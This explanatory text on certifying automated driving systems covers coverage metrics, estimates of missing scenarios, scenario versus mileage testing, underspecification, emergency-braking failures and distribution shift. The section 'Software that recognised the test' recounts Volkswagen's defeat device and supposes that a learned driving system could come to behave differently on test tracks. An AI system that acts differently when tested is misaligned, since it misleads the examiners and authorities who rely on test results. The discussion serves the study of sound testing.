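Since nobody can run every case, testers need a rule for when to stop. Most proposed rules use a measure of coverage, but these measures count very different things.

| Measure | What it counts | What 100% means |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter bins | Combinations of value ranges, such as a gap of 10 to 13 metres in light rain | Every combination contains at least one test |
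| t-wise | Combinations of values of any t parameters | Every such combination appears in some test |
| Tags | Pairs of a scenario type and a label, such as "cut-in" and "truck" | Every pair occurs at least n times |
| Time | Moments in recorded driving | Every moment belongs to a listed scenario type |
| Actors | Road users near the car in recorded driving | Each of them takes part in a listed scenario (a stricter version checks every moment that they are nearby) |
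| Scenario classes | Possible combinations of features, such as junction, rain and oncoming traffic | Every combination has occurred |

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, separate two questions that these measures answer. Tags show whether the collected scenarios cover the listed features of the ODD, while the measures for time and actors show whether the catalogue has missed anything in the recordings. They tried both on more than 40,000 km of driving that drones had filmed at six places on German motorways. From this they extracted over 200,000 scenarios of ten types. Every pair of a type and a tag occurred at least ten times, so the tag coverage was 100%. Yet about 25% of the recorded moments belonged to none of the ten types. Adding one more type, driving with no vehicle ahead, raised this coverage to 100% too.

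The tags in that experiment described vehicle types, positions and movements, but not light or weather. A catalogue could therefore reach full tag coverage without including a single cut-in under a low sun, and nobody could tell from the score that it was missing.

More detailed lists of features make full coverage much harder to reach. Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, divided 1,104 hours of simulated town driving into 113,767 segments and sorted them into classes by their features. When they considered only roads, lanes, signs and the car's own manoeuvres, the first 12,233 segments contained every possible class. When they added traffic, pedestrians, weather and time of day, all the segments together contained only 26% of the possible classes, and 3,702 never occurred. With an intermediate list of features, 15 of the 175 observed classes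 accounted for three quarters of the segments. Some of the missing classes may be practically impossible and others may simply be rare, but each lowers the coverage score by the same amount.

### Why full coverage does not mean low risk

If engineers divide everything the vehicle can meet into classes, the failure probability per scenario becomes

p = Σ πᵢ fᵢ

where πᵢ is the share of use that falls in class i and fᵢ is the chance that the system fails in a scenario drawn at random from that class. A coverage score contains neither number. It records only that each class has been tested, perhaps once.

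Suppose a catalogue has 100 classes and the system passes ten randomly drawn tests in each, or 1,000 in all. The tests cover every class, but ten passes are weak evidence about any one of them, because a system that fails in 26% of a class's scenarios still has a 5% chance of passing all ten. If that class makes up 40% of real driving but gets only 1% of the tests, the overall failure probability could be about 10%. Passing 1,000 tests drawn at random from real driving would have put the upper bound on that probability at 0.3%.

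Engineers can defend running ten tests per class of scenario if they choose the hardest cases and the system handles all the easier ones. With a learned driving system, they often cannot tell which cases are hardest, and the system may fail a case that lies between two it passed.

Estimating risk also requires the severity of the harm. To estimate risk, Op den Camp and de Gelder describe multiplying how often each scenario occurs by how likely a crash is and how serious the consequences would be, then adding up the results over the whole ODD. Frequencies can come from cars that continuously upload their driving data, and crash probabilities from simulation, if it is accurate enough. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes adding a probability model to the description of the ODD. But as *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical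 AI-based Systems* (2026) points out, knowing the probabilities does not change the coverage score if the rule requires a test for every combination of parameter bins, however unlikely.

Waymo's catalogue does not include how often each scenario occurs. Kusano and colleagues state that Waymo uses it to check the system's skills in avoiding collisions, not to estimate an overall crash rate.

The sum also includes a term for the situations that the catalogue omits. Suppose these make up 1 in 1,000 of the situations the vehicle meets. Even if the system never fails in any listed class, its overall failure probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000, because it might fail in every omitted situation. More tests from the list cannot lower that bound. A car that meets 200 situations a day would meet an omitted one about every five days. An assessor may reasonably believe that a system which handles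 everything on the list will also handle most of what is missing, but that belief needs its own grounds, as does the prior confidence in conservative Bayesian inference.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a design rather than from broken parts. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires developers to evaluate known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low. In practice, developers find hazards, remove them and extend the catalogue. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that this may never produce enough confidence. If much of the risk comes from a great many very rare hazards, finding enough of them before release may be too expensive for any developer.

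### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

Developers can estimate how much is missing without knowing what it is. Suppose they record 10,000 scenarios and sort them into kinds, and 40 of the scenarios turn out to be the only one of their kind. Then about 0.4% of future scenarios will be of a kind they have not yet recorded. In general the estimate is

f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of scenarios recorded. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) calls the quantity it estimates the missing probability mass.

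To see why it works, suppose we set aside one of the 10,000 recordings at random and compare it with the other 9,999. The chance that none of them is of the same kind is 40 in 10,000, because 40 of the recordings are the only ones of their kind. The next scenario on the road has about the same chance of being a new kind.

In this example, a catalogue built from the recordings leaves out about 4 in 1,000 of the situations the vehicle will meet, so passing every listed test could not establish a failure probability much below 0.4%. The actual failure rate could be lower or higher than that, because the system may cope with most kinds of situation missing from the catalogue and may still fail in kinds that are listed.

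Hauer and colleagues calculate how many scenarios developers must record to be confident that no type above a given frequency is missing. They treat this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets a child must buy to complete a set of football pictures. For a catalogue of 45 types, ruling out a missing type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios takes 46,561 recordings at 99% confidence. For a type that makes up 1 in 100,000, it takes between about 459,000 and 513,000, depending on the mix of known types. These figures are close to 4.6 divided by the frequency, the same rule that gives the number of clean tests needed for 99% confidence.

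This guarantee applies to each missing type separately. A thousand types that each occur once in a million scenarios together make up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, but each is too rare for the guarantee to cover. The Good–Turing estimate does account for them. About 44 of these types would appear exactly once in 46,561 recordings, and dividing 44 by 46,561 gives an estimate of about 0.1%.

Both methods assume that the recordings are independent random draws from the operational distribution, and that future driving will follow the same distribution. A hundred cut-ins from one traffic jam are not independent. Hauer and colleagues add that recording more driving in flat country will not reveal the scenarios typical of mountains, however complete the catalogue appears.

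The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of scenario. If all cut-ins are one kind, a single recorded cut-in counts as covering them all, and nobody will notice that none was recorded in low sun. If every difference in gap or light makes a new kind, every scenario is unique and the estimate is 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They extend the Good–Turing approach to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. When they divided activities finely by the sensor's angle and the intensity of movement, about 95% of expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. They found a similar share in records of 275 hospital admissions, but did not test driving data.

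In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, including engineers from Audi, estimated how many scenarios they would have to sample to see every category in a catalogue. They used a program to sort scenarios from German drone recordings into categories. To be 95% confident of having seen every category, including a hypothetical new one that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, they needed 3,853 samples with 64 categories but 35,773 with 253. The program had 9,841 scenarios to learn from, which would be more than enough for the coarser catalogue but far too few for the finer one. Using fewer categories makes a catalogue easier to complete but groups dissimilar situations together. The researchers found no reliable way to choose the right number.

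A category of scenarios is useful for testing if the system handles either all of them or none of them, because then one test represents the rest. To define such categories for a learned system, developers would already have to know where it fails.

### When scenario testing finds more faults than mileage

Even an incomplete catalogue can help engineers find and repair faults. It seems obvious that deliberately difficult tests would do this better than ordinary driving, but Zhao and colleagues show that it depends on where the fault lies. They adapt a model from software testing in which the system has a single fault, and the fault causes failures in a fraction q of real scenarios. If any of t tests triggers it, engineers repair it completely. Mileage testing amounts to drawing t scenarios at random from real use, so the average failure probability left afterwards is

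q(1 − q)^t

In the first example, the fault is spread evenly over all classes of scenario, as a general weakness in recognising pedestrians might be. Each scenario test has the same chance d of triggering it, so the average left after scenario testing is q(1 − d)^t. Scenario testing does better only if d is greater than q, that is, if the chosen tests trigger the fault more often than ordinary driving does. Suppose q is 1 in 10,000 and there are 10,000 tests. The fault then has a 37% chance of surviving mileage testing. If the engineers' scenario tests trigger it once in 2,000 times, its chance of surviving them is below 1%. If the engineers misjudge what is difficult and their tests trigger it only once in 50,000 times, that chance is 82%.

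In the second example, the fault lies within one class, and each test from that class is equally likely to trigger it under either method, so the methods differ only in how many tests they give the class. Scenario testing divides the tests equally among the classes, while mileage testing divides them according to each class's share of real driving. With 100 classes, scenario testing therefore does better if the class with the fault makes up less than 1% of driving, and mileage testing does better if it makes up more. The table shows the result for 10,000 tests and a fault that causes failures in 1% of the scenarios in its class.

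| Share of driving in the class with the fault | Failures per million scenarios before testing | Average left after scenario testing | Average left after mileage testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 5 | 2,000 | 732 | Practically none |

Scenario testing is better than mileage at removing the rare fault, but this advantage prevents less than one failure per million scenarios. Mileage is better at removing the common fault, and its advantage there is more than a thousand times as large. A developer who knows how often each class of scenario occurs can reduce scenario testing's disadvantage by running more tests on the common classes.

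Zhao and colleagues make the same point with what they call "5,000-year bugs", faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were this rare, compared with the third that Littlewood and Strigini reported for some large systems. Repairing a hundred such bugs removes less risk than repairing one "5-year bug". The number of faults found is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the system has become.

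But even a bug that causes only one failure in 5,000 years of operation matters in a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the fleet accumulates about 4,200 years of operation annually, so the bug will cause a failure nearly once a year on average. If that failure is likely to kill someone, a targeted search for the bug may well be worthwhile, since ordinary test driving would almost certainly miss it.

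Both examples assume that a repair removes the fault and introduces no new one. This is a strong assumption for a learned driving system, because engineers often repair it by retraining the model, which can also change how it responds in situations it used to handle well.

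## Why can a system pass its tests and fail in a case close to them?

Training determines a model's behaviour reliably only near the examples in its data. Between those examples, many responses fit the data equally well, so retraining can make a model fail in a situation it used to handle. For the same reason, a passed test is weaker evidence about similar cases for a model than for a brake. Developers make this problem worse, usually without bad intent, because they know many of the tests in advance and adjust the system until it passes them.

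### What training leaves open

The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in it favours 5 and 5 over 2 and 8. Training similarly leaves open which model will result. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples that the developers set aside at random and did not train on.

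If nearly every driver in a set of traffic recordings signals before cutting in, one model trained on them may come to rely mainly on the blinking light and another on the car's sideways drift. Both brake in time on the held-out recordings, so they get the same score, and the developers can't tell from it which cue their model uses. When a driver cuts in without signalling, only the model that relies on the drift brakes.

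A more familiar explanation for failures in use is misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Any model trained on those pictures would tend to use the ink, because it helps predict the diagnosis. Underspecification can cause failures even when the data contain no such misleading pattern, and then two models trained in the same way have different defects.

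To separate the two explanations, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the model's starting values. They then ran stress tests. Some compared results across subgroups of the data, some used data that differed from the training set in a known way, and others altered a single example to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. In computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, models with nearly equal scores on held-out data performed differently on the stress tests, whereas misleading data alone would have made them all worse by about the same amount.

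In a small experiment with a robot arm, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compared four such copies of a model, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds. Their errors on held-out data differed by about 1%, but the arm started to move in 2 of ten trials with one copy and in 3, 6 and 10 of ten with the others. Ten trials per copy are few, although chance alone would produce differences like these only about 4% of the time. For another type of model in the same study, chance could explain the differences between seeds.

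*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Both routes have the same location and traffic, but the second contains one change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Seven learned models succeeded less often on the changed routes, with an average relative drop of 22.8%. Two of them, SimLingo and TransFuser++, had nearly equal overall scores on the familiar routes, 80.9 and 80.8, but scored 62.2 and 67.5 on the changed ones. An examiner who saw only the familiar routes would have had no reason to prefer either model, although this is not underspecification in the strict sense because the two differ in design and sensors.

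Better sensors would not remove all of these failures. One model, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet it lost 69.5% of its score when lorries, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. The changed routes could still be driven. A rule-based driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues had adapted to the new scenarios succeeded on 95.3% of them, compared with 97.0% of the originals.

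### A few degrees at a junction

Fail2Drive changes what the car meets, but learned models can also fail when the scene stays the same and the car arrives in a slightly different position. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary turns at junctions. Developers mostly compare such models on NAVSIM, a benchmark that presents one recorded moment and scores the path a model plans for the next four seconds. Four published models scored between 88.6 and 91.7 on NAVSIM, close to the human driver's 94.5. On turns alone, their plans succeeded in 86% to 95% of cases.

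Gao and colleagues then let the same four models drive through turns in three simulators built from recordings of real streets, where each error changes the next camera image. The models passed 9% to 68% of the turns, depending on the model and the simulator. Replays of the recorded human drives passed 88% to 100%.

In one simulator, the car began each turn from eight slightly different starts, with offsets such as half a metre to the side or 3 degrees in heading. Most models passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns, and one model did so on 69%. Failures were hard to predict from the car's approach to the junction. Ten metres before it, the car's heading from four in five starts was within 2 degrees of its heading in runs that passed, but the car still failed from two in five of these starts.

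The researchers also retested turns that a model had passed, this time rotating the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. With this change, three models failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns respectively. The first two failed only when the car pointed towards the inside of the turn, and the third only when it pointed towards the outside. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. A tester would have to try both directions of rotation on each model to find out which was dangerous.

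One likely reason is that the models learned from recordings of human drivers, who seldom enter a junction at a bad angle and so provide few examples of how to recover from one. Gao and colleagues did not establish what inside the models makes the correction too small. They tested research models in simulation, and a commercial system may handle turns far better. Their results do show that passing from one starting position can be poor evidence of how a model will perform from a nearly identical one.

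### The neighbourhood around a passed case

Anyone who certifies a system from sampled cases has to assume something about the cases in between. Test rules rarely spell this assumption out, but Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, do. They propose a test in which an independent body checks a vehicle's competencies, meaning basic skills such as responding to a cut-in. If the vehicle passes a case, they assume that it will also, with high probability, pass any case within a certain distance. The riskier the case, the smaller this neighbourhood:

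γ(c) = 1 / δ(c)

Here c stands for the parameters of the case, δ(c) for its risk and γ(c) for the radius of the neighbourhood around it. Doubling the risk halves the radius, so if a case has two parameters, covering the same area takes about four times as many cases.

For the cut-in, the two parameters are the gap and the difference in speed when the other car starts to move over. The risk depends on how hard the tested vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. Liu and colleagues leave out trivial cases, which need braking of less than 0.27 m/s², and impossible ones, which need more than 7.06 m/s². They divide the rest into three levels and place the test cases more densely where the risk is higher. With a confidence target of 95%, this gives 36 cases.

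Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulated copy of a test site in Michigan. They ran each case three times, because the outcome can vary from run to run, and counted a single collision as a failure of the whole competency. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 competencies. These are some of the results:

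| Competency | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Another vehicle turns right ahead | 72 | 2.8% |
| An oncoming vehicle strays into the lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| A pedestrian suddenly crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |

Autoware never hit the pedestrian at the crosswalk, but it hit the one who stepped out away from it in nearly four out of five runs. In the left turn, only 7 of 273 runs ended in a collision. If those collisions had been scattered at random, a tester who tried 36 runs would have had a 39% chance of seeing none.

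The 95% figure for the cut-in needs careful reading. Liu and colleagues define the confidence, in simplified form, as

confidence = 1 − Σ q(c) h(c)

where h(c) is the chance of a hidden failure at case c, given the cases already passed, and q(c) is the weight of that case. The sum runs over the area that the neighbourhoods cover. In the cut-in example, they set the probability that a passed case has no hidden failure around it to 1. Every h(c) is then zero and the formula gives full confidence, whatever the number of cases. The 95% presumably refers to how much of the parameter range the neighbourhoods cover, and is no evidence that they are free of failures. If the 36 cases had been random draws, passing them all would only have put the failure probability below 8%. Everything beyond that comes from the assumption.

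A pass also doesn't show how close the vehicle came to failing. In the most demanding cut-in run, the required deceleration was 4.9 m/s² by the study's calculation, but Autoware braked at about 2 m/s², as it did in the other runs. The gap shrank to a fifth of its initial size. The run counts as a pass because the cars did not touch, but a slightly closer cut-in might well have caused a collision.

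For some systems, mechanics would justify a neighbourhood. Let m be the smallest gap that remained during a passed run, and suppose that changing the initial gap by one metre can change m by at most L metres. The vehicle then also passes every case whose initial gap is within

m / L

of the tested one, other things being equal. If L is 1, a pass with 3 metres to spare covers all cut-ins up to 3 metres closer. Engineers can calculate L for a car that reacts after a fixed delay and brakes at a fixed rate. With a learned system, they usually have no useful value for it, and the outcome can jump. If the network recognises the intruding car at 15 metres but takes it for part of the roadside at 14.5, half a metre separates a gentle stop from a collision at full speed.

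Testers could instead check the assumption by running random neighbours of passed cases and counting the failures. After 300 neighbours without a failure, the 3/n bound would put the failure rate among neighbours below 1%. Rotating the cars in the junction study was effectively a check of this sort, and the three models failed it in a fifth to a third of the turns when the error was on their weak side.

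Testing nearby cases shows whether a result holds only for the parameters that the testers vary. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true positions of all other road users and bypassed its perception, so light, weather and clothing could make no difference. For a car that relies on its own cameras, two cases with the same gap and speeds may differ greatly in ways that nobody measured.

### What reflective strips did to emergency braking

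A study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, gives an example. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three 2023 cars that brake automatically if the driver does not react to a pedestrian. Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed from either side. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the mannequin in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with 3-centimetre reflective strips on the limbs and joints, which help human drivers recognise a moving person.

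The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda CR-V did so in 84% of its trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in only 2%. These totals combine all the clothing and lighting conditions, so they don't show the effect of clothing by itself. The following averages do, because the cars all used low beams and the street lighting was always at the recommended 20 lux:

| Average reduction in speed | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Black with reflective strips |
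|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Mazda lost most of its speed without the strips but did not brake at all with them. The mannequin's path, the car's speed and the braking needed to avoid a collision were the same in both cases. A tester who judged how close cases are by the deceleration they require would have counted these two as identical, and one who relied on human judgement would have expected the strips to make the case easier.

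According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the CR-V had earned a rating of "advanced" in the institute's standard night test, in which the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. With the mannequin in white, the CR-V lost 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% in the brighter light of 20 lux. Engineers can test brakes near the unfavourable end of the range because they know which end that is, but the worst conditions for pedestrian detection may not be the ones they expect.

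Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials in each condition and did not calculate statistical significance. They could not say why two of the cars did not respond to the strips, though they suggest that the systems may have detected separate shapes instead of a person. The strips were also on black clothing, while road workers wear them on fluorescent fabric.

Later that year, the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested proper high-visibility workwear. Its *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers four cars, with five runs in each condition. At night, the Honda Accord avoided the mannequin twice when it wore ordinary clothing but never braked when it wore the workwear. The Chevrolet Malibu improved from one success to three and the Tesla Model 3 from four to five, while the Toyota Camry succeeded every time. Total successes rose only from 12 of 20 to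 13 of 20, which does not show how much the results changed for individual cars.

The collision rates don't apply to an ADS, because all these cars have driver-assistance systems, which are simpler. The Forester's results also show that a manufacturer can avoid the problem. But neither a buyer nor an authority could have predicted from the standard test which cars would have it.

### Software that recognised the test

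Another possible cause, according to Kidd and Spivey, is that test organisations use mannequins built to detailed specifications, which may encourage manufacturers to design systems narrowly around them. Car manufacturers have fitted their products to known tests before, deliberately in the best-known case.

Laboratories used to measure a car's exhaust on rollers, following a published sequence of speeds. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised this procedure from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emission controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.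 Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

The European Union had been preparing its own road tests since 2011 and made them binding after the scandal, starting with new types of car in September 2017. The car drives for 90 to 120 minutes in normal traffic, in towns, on country roads and on motorways, so software that detects the laboratory doesn't help it pass.

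An ADS has cameras, a map and a satellite position, so it could recognise a proving ground much more easily than a diesel engine could recognise a set of rollers. With hand-written software, an inspector can at least search for the instruction that changes the car's behaviour. But a learned driving system might come to treat test tracks differently without anyone intending it or writing an instruction that an inspector could find. This could happen if much of its training data on pedestrians showed mannequins on moving platforms.

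### Fitting a system without cheating

Fitting a system to its tests usually involves no deception. A developer runs the known tests, sees which ones the system fails, changes it and tries again. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an entry for a driving challenge in one of the simulators from the junction study, openly states that "the exam is our development set". The developers used the exam to select the training recipe, the rules applied while driving and the random seed of the model they submitted. If seeds alone can make models behave differently, choosing the seed with the best exam result favours one that happens to suit the exam.

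In the junction study, the developers of five of the seven models had trained them or reported results on one of the three simulators. Each of the five did best on that simulator. On average, they passed 64% of the turns there and 36% on the other two. Fitting to the simulator explains only part of this gap, because some models had also trained on scenes of the same kind. Anyone who saw only a model's result on its developers' simulator would have overestimated how well it turns elsewhere.

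Repairing the failures that a test reveals may improve little except the test result. Gao and colleagues trained their own model further by pushing the car off its line at junctions and teaching it to return. It then recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a copy trained for just as long without them. A technical service that retested only the pushes would have recorded a clear improvement. But the model passed no more turns when driving undisturbed, and in one simulator it passed 17 percentage points fewer.

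Repeated use of a test can mislead even if the developer learns only whether each version passed. A version that fails in 10% of cut-ins has about a 2% chance of passing 36 random cases. If a developer trains 50 such versions, each with its faults in different places, there is a 68% chance that at least one of them passes. The version that passes is no better than the rest, and would again have about a 2% chance of passing 36 new cases. An authority that sees only the final pass would apply the 3/n bound and wrongly put the failure probability below about 8%.

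A fixed set of cases also loses value when testers apply it to a different system, as with the recorded lane change that a more cautious version never made. *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2020) shows by counterexample that a case that works well for one system can miss another system's faults. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally no better than testing at random, because a recording may be demanding for one system and irrelevant to another. They recommend keeping the type of scenario and searching in simulation for cases that are hard for the system being tested.

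Reusing test cases is still useful because if a new version fails a case that the old one passed, the developer has found something that got worse. But a long series of passes on the same cases is much weaker evidence that the system drives well in general.

### Tests that the manufacturer cannot foresee

An authority can make it harder to fit a system to the test by keeping the exact cases secret, drawing them at random or varying details that a standard test leaves fixed. UN Regulation 157 already lets the technical service choose most of the test values. Kidd and Spivey propose dressing test mannequins in different clothes. Liu and colleagues vary the surrounding traffic on every lap of a separate test that estimates the crash rate, partly so that nobody can prepare for a particular sequence.

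Choosing test cases at random makes the verdict depend more on luck. If two manufacturers' systems both fail in 2% of cut-ins and each is tested on its own 36 random cases, each has a 48% chance of passing them all. About half the time, one manufacturer would get an approval and the other would not, although their systems are equally good. With 300 cases each, both would almost certainly fail, but 300 runs on a proving ground cost far more than 36. Giving both systems the same cases removes some of the luck, provided that neither manufacturer knows them beforehand. Drawing the same number of cases from each level of risk also helps, since neither manufacturer then gets an unusually easy set.

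Tailoring test cases to each system raises a harder question of fairness. If testers search for each system's weak points separately, as Pretschner and colleagues recommend, no two manufacturers face the same test. Equal treatment would then have to mean using the same search method and the same amount of searching for every system. Even so, a manufacturer whose system failed could reasonably ask whether the method happened to favor a rival's design.

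The tests also become harder to repeat. A manufacturer whose system fails has to be able to reproduce the case to repair the fault and to contest the result. The technical service can make this possible by recording every parameter and disclosing the case after the test. When the manufacturer resubmits the repaired system, the service can rerun the failed case and add new ones, because the developer may have fitted the system only to the old case.

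Europe's on-road emissions tests are less precise than laboratory tests because no two drives in traffic are alike and portable equipment measures less accurately. The rules therefore limit the route and the weather and allow a margin. At first, a car could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, partly to give manufacturers time to adapt. From 2020, it could emit 1.43 times the limit. An authority can't easily allow a similar margin for collisions with pedestrians.

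A technical service can also surprise a manufacturer with a secret test case only once, because the tested car's cameras and logs record it.

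## Does the evidence survive a change of city, season or software?

Even if a technical service draws its test cases at random and keeps them secret, it tests only one version of the software, in one region and over a limited period. Suppose a system passes 3,000 scenarios drawn at random from everyday driving around a dry city. By the 3/n bound, its failure probability there is below 1 in 1,000. Then the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainy city, or winter arrives, or every car downloads a retrained model. How far the bound still applies depends on which of these changes has happened.

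### What changes when the surroundings change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations in training or testing and the mix in use. In the formula p = Σ π(x) f(x), the shares π(x) change. Heavy rain may make up 1% of scenarios around the dry city and 20% around the rainy one. The car handles heavy rain no better or worse than before, but encounters it twenty times as often.

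The rainy city may also have trams, while the dry city has none. The 3,000 tests would then contain no evidence about f(x) for trams, and neither would 3 million tests in the dry city.

Sometimes a familiar scene calls for different behaviour. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping. In New York City this is illegal unless a sign permits it, and in Germany it requires a green-arrow sign. The same turn can therefore be legal in one place and illegal in another, so f(x) changes even though the scene and the software stay the same. Machine learning researchers call this concept shift, and call a change in the mix of scenes covariate shift.

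Manufacturers can at least look up differences in the law, but applying them is harder. The UN's draft rules for automated driving required a system to obey the traffic rules wherever it operates. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the US car industry, told NHTSA that it supported this as a design objective but not as a federal standard. It argued that states and localities write American traffic law, that the rules often require judgement, and that there is no practicable way to regulate a different software version for every jurisdiction.

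All these changes can occur inside the ODD. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the same draft, the manufacturer must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other road users. This description can keep a car out of snow it was not designed for, but not out of a city where a permitted condition, such as heavy rain, is more common.

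Whether a change counts as a new mix also depends on how finely engineers describe the situations. If they record only the gap and the closing speed, a cut-in at 15 metres is the same x in sunshine and in a downpour. After a move to the rainy city, the car would meet the harder, wet version more often, so it would seem to have become worse at that cut-in even though it had not.

### How far a bound stretches

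If only the mix changes, there is a simple limit on how much worse things can get. Suppose no situation is more than w times as frequent in use as it was in testing. Then

p_use = Σ π_use(x) f(x) ≤ w Σ π_test(x) f(x) = w × p_test

and n clean tests guarantee, with 95% confidence, a failure probability of at most 3w/n instead of 3/n. The low-sun fault reaches this limit exactly on the commuter road, where w is 10.

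In the rainy city w is 20, so the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 2%. Counting the tests gives the same figure. About 30 of the 3,000 tests took place in heavy rain, and passing all 30 only shows that the system fails in less than about 10% of such scenarios. If heavy rain makes up 20% of the city's driving, failures in rain alone could bring the overall failure rate to 20% of 10%, or 2%.

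This is the worst case, in which every failure happens in heavy rain. If the system fails three times as often in heavy rain as otherwise, its failure probability rises by only 37%, from 0.1% to about 0.14%. If rain makes no difference, the probability stays at 0.1%. Too few of the 3,000 tests took place in heavy rain to establish which of these cases applies.

The testers can keep their earlier results and add tests in heavy rain. If the system passes 570 more, making 600 in all, it can fail in at most about 0.5% of rainy scenarios. Since these make up 20% of scenarios in the rainy city, their failures add up to at most 0.1% of the total, which was the original limit. Failures in dry weather don't raise this limit, because the clean tests limit dry and rainy failures together, and the worst case already assumes that every failure happens in rain. Reaching the same limit with a new random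 sample from the rainy city would have taken 3,000 tests.

The guarantee can weaken further when several conditions change at once. Suppose the share of driving in the dark also doubles, from 25% to 50%, and that darkness and rain are unrelated. Heavy rain in the dark then becomes 40 times as common, and the guarantee weakens to 4%. Each condition the engineers add to their description either raises w or leaves it unchanged. A coarse description keeps w small, but f(x) may then change when the car moves, in which case the derivation fails.

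For situations missing from the tests, w is infinite. As with the gaps in a catalogue, only their frequency limits the damage:

p_use ≤ w × p_test + u

where u is the share of scenarios that the tests did not contain, or in which the correct behaviour is now different, and w applies to the rest. If 1 scenario in 500 involves a tram, no number of clean tests in the dry city can bring the guarantee below 0.2%. Testing with trams can: after 300 clean encounters the system fails in less than 1% of them, and their contribution falls to 0.002%. Someone has to notice first that there are trams.

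### Learned models in a new country

The bound describes the worst case, so experiments are needed to show how much a learned model's accuracy drops in practice. In *Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues took models that locate other cars in three dimensions, trained them on recordings from one country and tested them on recordings from another. Accuracy fell drastically, mainly because of differences in car size rather than in streets, light or sensors. American cars are larger on average, but models trained on German traffic still predicted boxes the size of German cars around them.

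A correctly centred box can fail just because it is the wrong size. A box of 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 metres fills only 60% of a car that measures 4.8 by 1.9 by 1.7 metres, and the usual scoring rule for cars requires an overlap of 70%. Wang and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy with a simple correction based on the average car size in the new country. A large drop in accuracy can therefore be easy to fix if engineers find the cause.

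Detection scores also don't measure failure rates. If a model places the rear of the car ahead half a metre too far away, the score counts that error equally in a tight cut-in, where it matters, and on an otherwise empty road, where it hardly matters at all.

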